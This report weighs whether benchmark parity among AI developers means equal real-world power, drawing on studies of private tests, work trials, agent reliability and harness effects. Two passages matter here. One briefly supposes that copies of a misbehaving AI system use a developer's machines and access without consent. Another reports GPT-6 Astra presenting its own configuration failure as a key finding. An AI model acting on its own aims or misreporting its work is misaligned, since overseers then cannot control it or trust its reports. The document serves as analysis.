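# Benchmark parity and real-world power among AI developers

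## The question and why it matters

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and independent testers compare the models on the same sets of tasks. At the end of 2026, the top scores are close together. Two developers have reached benchmark parity when their best models score about the same. Some people find this parity reassuring because they think it means no single company could dominate the rest. Whether that follows depends on how closely scores are related to real-world power, which here means the ability to bring about intended effects in the economy, politics, security or research, even against resistance.

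Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Several developers have models with similar scores.
2. So their models are about equally capable.
3. So the developers are about equally powerful.
4. So no developer can dominate the others, and neither can any AI system that a developer runs.

The rest of this report tests steps 2 and 3, the inferences from similar scores to equal capability and from equal capability to equal power. The opening claim is largely a matter of record. The final step is also open to question, since two equals can join forces against everyone else, but that is true of any balance of power and has little to do with AI. If step 2 or 3 fails, we lose one reason to think that no company will dominate, but that doesn't prove that one will.

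This reasoning is already used in policy arguments. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin argues that because the gap between American and Chinese models is narrow, the United States should limit its chip export controls to military and weapons threats. An official who thought that power lay mainly in computing capacity could want to keep the controls despite the same narrow gap. That official would also track data centers rather than the leaderboards Graylin would follow.

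### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or bugs to fix in a computer program, with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers a narrow range, so testers often combine several. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, merges many benchmarks into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

The model being tested is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers and takes a great deal of computing power before the model can do any useful work. Inference is running the finished model, which takes more computing power with every use. Models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one, and suppliers charge by the token. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists the price of one leading Chinese model at $2 per million tokens read and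 $10 per million written, half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer's inference compute, the computing power it has for running models, limits how many copies of a model it can run at once.

An agent is a model inside software that lets it act as well as answer. It can run programs, search the web or send messages, and it works through many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one.

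Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a company the developer has licensed. This difference directly affects power, because the developer of a closed model can count the copies, charge for them and shut them off, while the developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control on release.

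A developer's power also differs from the power of the AI systems it runs, though both depend on largely the same resources. The developer has money, staff, contracts and legal standing, while the systems have whatever the developer and its customers have connected them to, including machines to run on, code they can change and accounts they can use. While the systems do as they are told, their power is part of the developer's. If many copies pursued aims of their own, they would use the same machines and access without anyone's consent until somebody cut them off. A misbehaving system might therefore run ten times as many copies at a developer with ten times a rival's inference compute. The hope that rival systems of equal ability would hold such a system in check depends on equal scores meaning equal power, as does the similar hope about companies.

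### The scores at the end of 2026

Three American companies are within a few points of one another at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Open-weight models are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) used a different combined index, on which Fable 5.2 led with 368 on December 3. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points, about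 the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5, and the lag in cybersecurity is longer. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March (Lynch 2026, *Inside the AI Index*). The ratings behind that percentage were 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance (The Next Web 2026). All of these figures are for released models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private (Raschka 2026).

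The gaps in investment and computing infrastructure are much larger. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, which Lynch puts at 23 times China's $12.4 billion. Lynch cautions that private figures alone probably understate China's spending, because the state invests through its own funds. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The United States also has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk (2026). Either all this spending has achieved very little, or its benefits barely show up in benchmark scores. The Next Web, comparing the investment with the 2.7% gap, described model performance as "the only metric that arguably matters", which is the claim in dispute.

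A developer can score close to the best models and still lack the computing capacity to meet demand. In July 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model about three months behind the best closed ones on Raschka's measure. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. But Moonshot was also about to release the weights, which would let other organizations run K3 on their own machines. The model could then spread well beyond what Moonshot could serve, though Moonshot would not control those copies.

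### Who thinks what

Some writers argue that the spread of capable AI is a safeguard. In his introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, the company's chief technology officer, recalls that one company tried to own the way into the web and an open community prevented it. He sees the same contest under way in AI. The report puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price. Mozilla exists to promote open software, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising, but the gap has narrowed over the years. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* gives Meta's open-weight Llama 2 a score of 39.9 on a composite of four benchmarks, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, an open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

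Graylin argues more fully against the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that rivals can no longer contest it. In Graylin's view, AI development is a continuous process that competitors can copy, with no finish line. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The gap between American and Chinese frontier models, once an estimated 12 to 14 months, shrank to two or three months while the United States was tightening its export controls. Among users of the programming tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. Graylin concludes that any advantage based on software is temporary.

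That is good evidence that a developer cannot keep a capability to itself for long. It is weaker evidence about power, because it does not show what a leader could do in two or three months, or what a follower can do with a model once it has caught up.

On the second matter, Graylin moves closer to a different camp, which thinks scale of use decides who has the advantage. Graylin writes that once good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes to whoever deploys AI most effectively across an economy, and that China may be doing this better. Business Today's *Moving beyond datacenter geniuses* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also places the advantage outside the model, in an organization's capture of its own unwritten knowledge, though Microsoft sells the software that would hold much of that knowledge. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argues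 in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that their long-run contest with closed models depends more on economics than on ability. He expects open models to gain ground in repetitive automation, and thinks closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. The policy researcher Lennart Heim instead emphasizes total computing power, where the United States is far ahead.

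These writers disagree about who is winning, but they agree that near-equal benchmark scores do not settle the question. That is hard to reconcile with half of Graylin's case. If advantage comes from deployment, two developers with equal models can have very unequal power, and the spread of models does not guarantee otherwise. The two halves of the case are consistent only if an advantage from deployment is slow to build and open to challenge, so that it never becomes the kind of lead Graylin calls a mirage. That may well be true, but benchmark scores cannot establish it.

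### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, drew the distinction most sharply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the property to study is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that intelligence matters far less. (Their definition is wider than the one used here, since it requires neither intention nor resistance.) They also argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in applications. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but as Narayanan notes in a set of slides, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." The exam emphasizes recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, and largely omits practical skills that are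 hard to put into a standardized test.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe four stages between a new AI capability and its effects. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the least predictable because it often needs many parties to act together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. They argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design.

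The large gains of 2026 therefore do not refute them. They predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing fast, and they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. Rapid change outside the laboratories would count against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about AI and society as a whole, and discuss competition between developers only in passing. Their distinction partly supports the reassuring conclusion when applied to developers. If effects have to wait for products, training and institutional change, a leader cannot turn a few months' advantage in scores into dominance. But a follower that matches the leader's scores has caught up only at the first of the four stages. It may have few customers and nobody trained to use what it makes, and a better model will not supply them. So Narayanan and Kapoor can agree that no developer will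 dominate through capability alone while rejecting the usual argument for that conclusion. They favor spreading powerful AI widely to prevent the concentration of power, but they think policy has to bring that about.

Critics accept the slow start but doubt that it will last. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, since the impacts may be gradual only at first. It concludes, contrary to Mozilla, that the United States and its allies must keep control of where the technology goes. In a friendlier reply, the technology publisher O'Reilly agrees that factories and farms do not change overnight but finds that the essay only touches on scale. AI lets its users do things in volumes and at speeds that were impossible before, which is both an advantage and a danger.

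Much of this disagreement is about how many of the four stages a developer can skip. A law firm has to reorganize its work before a model changes the practice of law, and courts and clients also have a say. A developer that uses its own models for its own research, on its own computers, needs far less cooperation from others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to constrain even such a developer. If they are wrong about this case, a developer could turn computing power into real-world power well before the rest of the economy adapts.

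## What a benchmark score leaves out

Equal scores mean equal ability only if a benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of the work people want done, and there are three main reasons to doubt that they are. Developers train their models on tasks like the ones in the tests. Most tests consist of short tasks whose answers a program can check. And a score is an average, so it doesn't show how often a model fails at a task it has completed before. All three can make a model less useful than its score suggests, but they matter for comparing developers only if they affect followers more than leaders.

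### Training for the test

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if the benchmark's questions and answers get onto the web and a developer collects them as training data. A less obvious problem can arise even without leaked answers. Much recent training consists of letting a model attempt tasks that a program can grade, then reinforcing the behavior that earned a good grade. Benchmark designers also look for tasks that a program can grade, so the training tasks end up resembling the benchmark even if nobody intends it, and a model can improve more on the benchmark than at the job.

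Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes a market that helps followers keep up on benchmarks. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments, simulated workspaces with tasks and an automatic grader. Followers, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese developers to keep up on a popular index as long as somebody can build environments that mirror its tests.

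More broadly, Lambert objects to reducing the gap to one number. The most quoted index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines about ten tests, and the kinds of task the industry cares about change every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT's release they were chat, mathematics and simple code; by early 2026 they were complex programming and other work for agents. The leading developers are now moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is harder to get than it is for code. A follower can therefore narrow the gap on the current index while falling behind on the work that comes next. The problem also affects models that are neither Chinese nor open-weight. Lambert's main example is Google's Gemini 3, which had superb scores but, in his words, "remarkable irrelevance" among the agents people were using.

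Lambert says the Chinese developers' models are genuinely strong. He presumes these developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, but calls it naive to attribute their standing to that. He does notice a lack of robustness when he uses the models. In long sessions, he has to clear an open model's working memory and start again more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex.

Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Epoch AI's index at first put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, though its later figures for both are slightly higher. Lee split the scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A company that mainly wanted code written would have done better with Fable, despite its lower overall score.

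### Private and new tests

If followers practice for the tests more than leaders do, they should fall further behind on questions they have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run WeirdML, a private programming test, looked for this effect in nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot download. It divided each benchmark's scores into levels, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each level. The time between the two dates is one measurement of the lag. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels on its release in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later.

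In about 110 such measurements, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

Several flaws probably inflate the lag measured on private tests. OpenAI paid for one of these tests, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes slightly degrade the models' performance. All three tests that the analysts class as reasoning tests are private, so some of the extra lag may come from a real weakness in reasoning rather than from a lack of exposure to the questions. The finding that followers look better on public tests seems credible, but it is much less certain that their true lag is twice as long.

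A new test is a similar check, because developers have had little time to train for it. SemiAnalysis released one called GDPx on November 1, 2026, with 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The best model from any other developer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. Safety filters that block some cybersecurity and biology tasks lower the two leaders' scores, so their lead in underlying ability may be larger.

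When progress is fast, a model can have little more than half the leader's score on a very hard test without being far behind in time, even though that difference looks much bigger than the few points between the top companies on Epoch's index. Gemini 4 Carbon scored about one point below the best result at the start of the same month. That result was 12%, from Claude Opus 5.5 on the day GDPx came out.

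### Short tasks and real work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that testers choose clean tasks with a definite end because they need to run benchmarks often and grade them automatically. OpenAI tried harder than most to make its GDPval benchmark realistic, and hundreds of experts helped to write its tasks, which came from many occupations. GPT-5.2 reached the experts' level on GDPval, but the economic effects of AI remained muted.

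Epoch instead gave models its own employees' work. In the first full round, in October 2026, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research, and research project design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch then judged the work by the standards it uses for its staff.

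Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The requirements the models missed were often the ones that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

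Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's own index. The trial was small and took place at one unusual organization, and the staff may have been biased because they were judging whether models could do their own jobs. It is still better evidence about work than another set of exam questions.

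In the trial, Fable 5.1 and Astra had similar index scores and did equally well at work, so the index was a decent guide to how the top models compared. But the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, on which the closed models did best. That fits the evidence from private tests, though 11 tasks are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

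The October trial also shows why a modest difference in ability can matter a good deal in practice. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An employer hands over a task when a model meets the required standard. If the model falls just short, a person still has to find and fix its mistakes, while a model well above the standard may be no more useful for that task than one that barely meets it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports all-or-nothing results, giving the share of paid freelance projects on which human judges rated the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The share was 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test first came out, although part of the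 rise comes from better software around the models.

### Averages and reliability

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a mistake at any one of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it only about 8% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two agents would score 99% and 95% and look nearly equal. On ten-step tasks, they would score about 90% and 60%. The better agent has about an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while the other is more likely to fail than succeed on any task longer than 13 steps.

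The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents check their work, which changes the result a lot. If the weaker agent noticed and fixed four out of every five of its mistakes, only 1% of its steps would end in an uncorrected error, and it would match the stronger one. An agent's performance therefore depends partly on how often it errs and partly on whether it can recognize its errors.

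Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues measured both in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which follows up Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier complaint about benchmarks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other benchmark simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions.

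Running an agent on the same tasks several times shows how consistent it is, which an average score does not. Suppose two agents both score 80%. The first always solves the same 80% of the tasks and fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance on every task. A customer can learn which jobs the first agent does reliably, but the second has only a 33% chance of getting any particular job right five times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.36.

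Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Many models still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The models' stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which an agent must do to catch its own mistakes. Some of the newest models got worse at this.

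Rabanser and colleagues found, however, that models from the three leading companies are similarly reliable, and they describe the problem as a plateau across the industry. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Unreliability helps explain why high scores have not changed the economy more, but it does little to explain why one of these three companies might be more powerful than another. Whether followers are less reliable is an open question, since the study included no open-weight models and used one kind of agent software per benchmark.

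Models' scores differ more on longer simulated tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in nine-hour workdays with changing duties and company rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the others completed less than 20%. Small differences in performance at each step would produce gaps like these over a long day, but so would a plain difference in ability.

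### The size of the hidden gap

People who trust the scores can reasonably reply that models which do well on one test usually do well on others, and that an index would be useless if they did not. The comparison of public and private tests partly supports them. The two sets had no benchmark in common, yet the lag rose and fell in much the same way on both, which would not happen if a developer only trained for the tests.

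The part of the gap that public tests miss also amounts to months. Open-weight models were about four months further behind on the private tests than on the public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's index, and if the private tests increased that lag in the same proportion, it would be five or six months. This is a rough guess, since the index differs from the public tests in that comparison. There is no sign that public tests miss a gap that large among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although the GDPx results suggest that Google may be somewhat further behind than its index score implies.

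A lead of a few months can matter if that much progress decides whether an agent can do a job unattended, because only the leader's agent can do that job until others catch up. The advantage is temporary unless the leader uses the time to gain something lasting, such as customers or a faster research program. The estimate is also least secure for research. Writing for the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so a gap there could grow without showing up in the scores.

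Differences in ability that benchmarks miss can explain part of the gap between the leaders and the open-weight followers, but little of any difference in power among the leaders. They cannot be the whole explanation in either case, because one company may be able to do far more than another with the same open-weight model.

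## Agent software around the model

Two organizations can get different results from the same model if they run it in different programs. Such a program, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model instructions, tools and a record of the work so far. A better harness could give a developer an advantage over a rival whose model is just as good. It can also change a benchmark score, because most tests of agents measure a model and a harness together.

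### How a harness works

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with Qwen Code, a programming harness, as it fixes a bug. The harness first assembles a text containing its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request to fix a failing test. Given this text, the model outputs a request to run the test. The harness runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. In the following cycles, the harness opens the relevant files, changes one of them and runs the test again, each time at the model's request. The job ends when the test passes.

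The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the whole history each time. That history grows with every cycle, but the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long job the harness may have to cut or summarize older material, and the model can make mistakes if it later needs something the harness removed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also counts storing files, checking results and enforcing limits on what the agent may do among a harness's jobs.

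Some harnesses do very little of this. Mini-SWE-agent, which is free, gives the model a command line as its only tool and never trims the history, so an attempt ends if the history outgrows the context window. Anthropic's commercial product, Claude Code, has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. It summarizes long histories automatically and can start other agents to search or plan. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every call total 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode (a free harness with many of the features of a commercial one) and 16,600 in Claude Code. Over 100 calls, that is 80,000 tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 1.66 million for Claude Code, although suppliers charge less for text they have just processed.

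### The case that harnesses matter greatly

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often affects performance more than the choice between models of similar ability. If so, two developers at benchmark parity could have agents that perform very differently in practice.

Some of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, and it reached 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. Differences between harnesses are much larger on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that Kapoor and Narayanan work on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in one harness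 and 34% in another. GPT-5 went from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models with three harnesses on 100 bug-fixing tasks, trying each combination twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. In six of nine comparisons, switching harness reversed the order of two models. But the researchers had picked models that were close together on a leaderboard, so small differences between them were expected, and had designed the harnesses to range from bare to elaborate. The experiment shows that a harness can matter more than the choice among near-equal models, but it doesn't show that competing products differ this much.

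### Harness changes and plain reruns

Agents' results vary between runs, so two harnesses can get different scores by chance. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks four of the models completed in each run.

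| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Across all seven models, rerunning the same harness typically changed the result on 13% of these tasks. Switching harnesses also changed the result on 13%, and switching models changed it on 26%. No harness was best for every model.

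Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, which gives twelve comparisons between pairs of harnesses running the same model. In eight of these, the results rule out a difference of more than 5 points, with the usual allowance for chance. The clearest exceptions involved Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. A likely cause is that OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

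For some models, costs varied more between harnesses than scores did. On the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM, Claude Code completed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference that could easily be chance, but each success cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. The harness with the shortest instructions isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a smaller study, in which pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points but tokens per completed task differed by a factor of up to 40. A developer short of computing power might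 care more about efficiency than about a few points of accuracy, since an efficient harness lets it do more work with the same machines.

In February 2026, METR asked whether commercial harnesses did better than the simple ones it uses for its own tests. These tests measure a model's time horizon, roughly the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a basic loop of acting and looking at the result. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in a harness where some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it repeatedly drew random samples from the results. Claude Code beat the basic loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's other harness in 14.5%. METR points out that both products are mostly for people who check on the agent as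 it works, which its tests do not allow. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, even though no user was present.

### Why the studies disagree

Many of the large differences come from single runs, but chance alone cannot explain a gap of 34 points. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 6 points.

A poor connection between the harness and the test can lower a model's score far more. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model in the same harness, OpenClaw, with two connections to its test. With the basic one, the model had to write out its changes in a strict format, and the testing software could not apply 69% of them. The model solved 19.3% of the problems. With the better connection, it edited the files directly and solved 71.2%.

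After all seven harnesses were properly connected, a given model's scores, averaged over three runs, still differed by 10 to 24 points between harnesses. GenericAgent, the cheapest harness, always scored lowest. Scores differed by 4 to 10 points among the five harnesses other than GenericAgent and one derived from it.

Some comparisons also include harnesses that are poorly suited to the task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard gaps are between a programming harness and a general-purpose one. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) found gaps of 28 to 44 points for three small models across six harnesses. Each model scored lowest in one of two harnesses that impose a set order of stages instead of letting the model decide what to do next. The study ran both without some of the testing they normally do.

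Agent software tends to help older and weaker models more with fixing bugs. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In the paper's own tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest.

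On ProgramBench, by contrast, where an agent has to write an entire program from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from a complex harness. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 52.3 in Claude Code. A weak model may be unable to use the extra tools, while a strong one needs them to organize a large job. So harness gains may not keep shrinking as models improve, because people will also give them bigger jobs.

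There is little evidence from other kinds of work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about equally well on spreadsheet tasks in all three of Liu and Han's harnesses. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences on 98 research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points lower there.

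For a capable model on well-defined programming tasks, the choice among good harnesses probably changes the score by a few points. A bad match between model and harness can lower the score by 10 or 15 points, and on large, open-ended projects a good harness may raise it by about as much.

### Whether the advantage lasts

Even a 10-point gain gives a developer little advantage if its rivals can use the same harness or build an equally good one, and in most cases they can. OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are free, and Liu and Han ran Chinese models in Claude Code itself. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) presents software that redirects Claude Code's requests to any model the user chooses.

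The company that makes a model does not necessarily make the best harness for it. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine harnesses that ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic's Claude Code came last with 58.0%, and ForgeCode, from an outside firm, came first with 79.8%. Some of the outside firms may have tuned their harnesses to this test, so the gap in ordinary use could be smaller.

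*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) avoided that problem by using 80 tasks that were either private or too recent to be in the models' training data. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of them in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one that works with any supplier's model. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. The better harness for Opus may depend on the type of task. Opus did 9 points worse in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one on tasks from existing software projects, but 24 points better on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed that split only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Each solved task cost about 1.2 times as much in the neutral harness with GPT-5.5, and apparently 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus, though missing usage records make the Opus figure uncertain. A developer's own harness may therefore save customers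 some money even when it solves no more tasks.

Followers can also copy the useful parts of a harness without matching all its engineering. Hu and colleagues added five common components to mini-SWE-agent, including file tools and specialized helper agents. On ProgramBench, this simple version achieved about four fifths of Claude Code's improvement.

Software can now improve harnesses automatically, and the improvements often carry over to other developers' models. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes a harness that a search process developed using OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The harness raised that model's score on Terminal-Bench from 72.2% to 80.6% and helped all six other models tested. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, gained the most, rising from 50.0% to 73.3%, slightly above the OpenAI model's score with its original harness. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness that the researchers had refined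 for a Google model added 17.3 points to GLM-5's score on coding tasks and 2.6 points to Claude Opus 4.8's. A leading developer that published a better harness might therefore help its followers more than itself.

A long head start in harness development may not give a developer much advantage either. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model and found no significant improvement in the number of bugs fixed, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Liu and Han tested a year-old release of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and it scored within one task of the current version on the 45 hard tasks. Both tests used 50 tasks or fewer, so they could have missed an improvement of several points.

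The best argument for a lasting advantage is that a developer can train its model and harness together. Thangarajah and colleagues tested open-weight models that their makers had trained further on records of agents at work. One solved 49.7% of the problems when run in OpenHands, the harness its training records came from, but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote tool calls in a format OpenCode could not read. Before this extra training, the models' scores varied much less between harnesses. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that when researchers improved a model and its harness together, much of the gain depended on keeping the pair together.

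This could especially hurt open-weight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI can steer customers toward the harness they trained their models for, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it in any harness and may score lower than the published result. However, the models in that study were small, with about 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is many times larger, and its scores stayed within about 3 points of each other across all three of Liu and Han's harnesses on their larger set of tasks.

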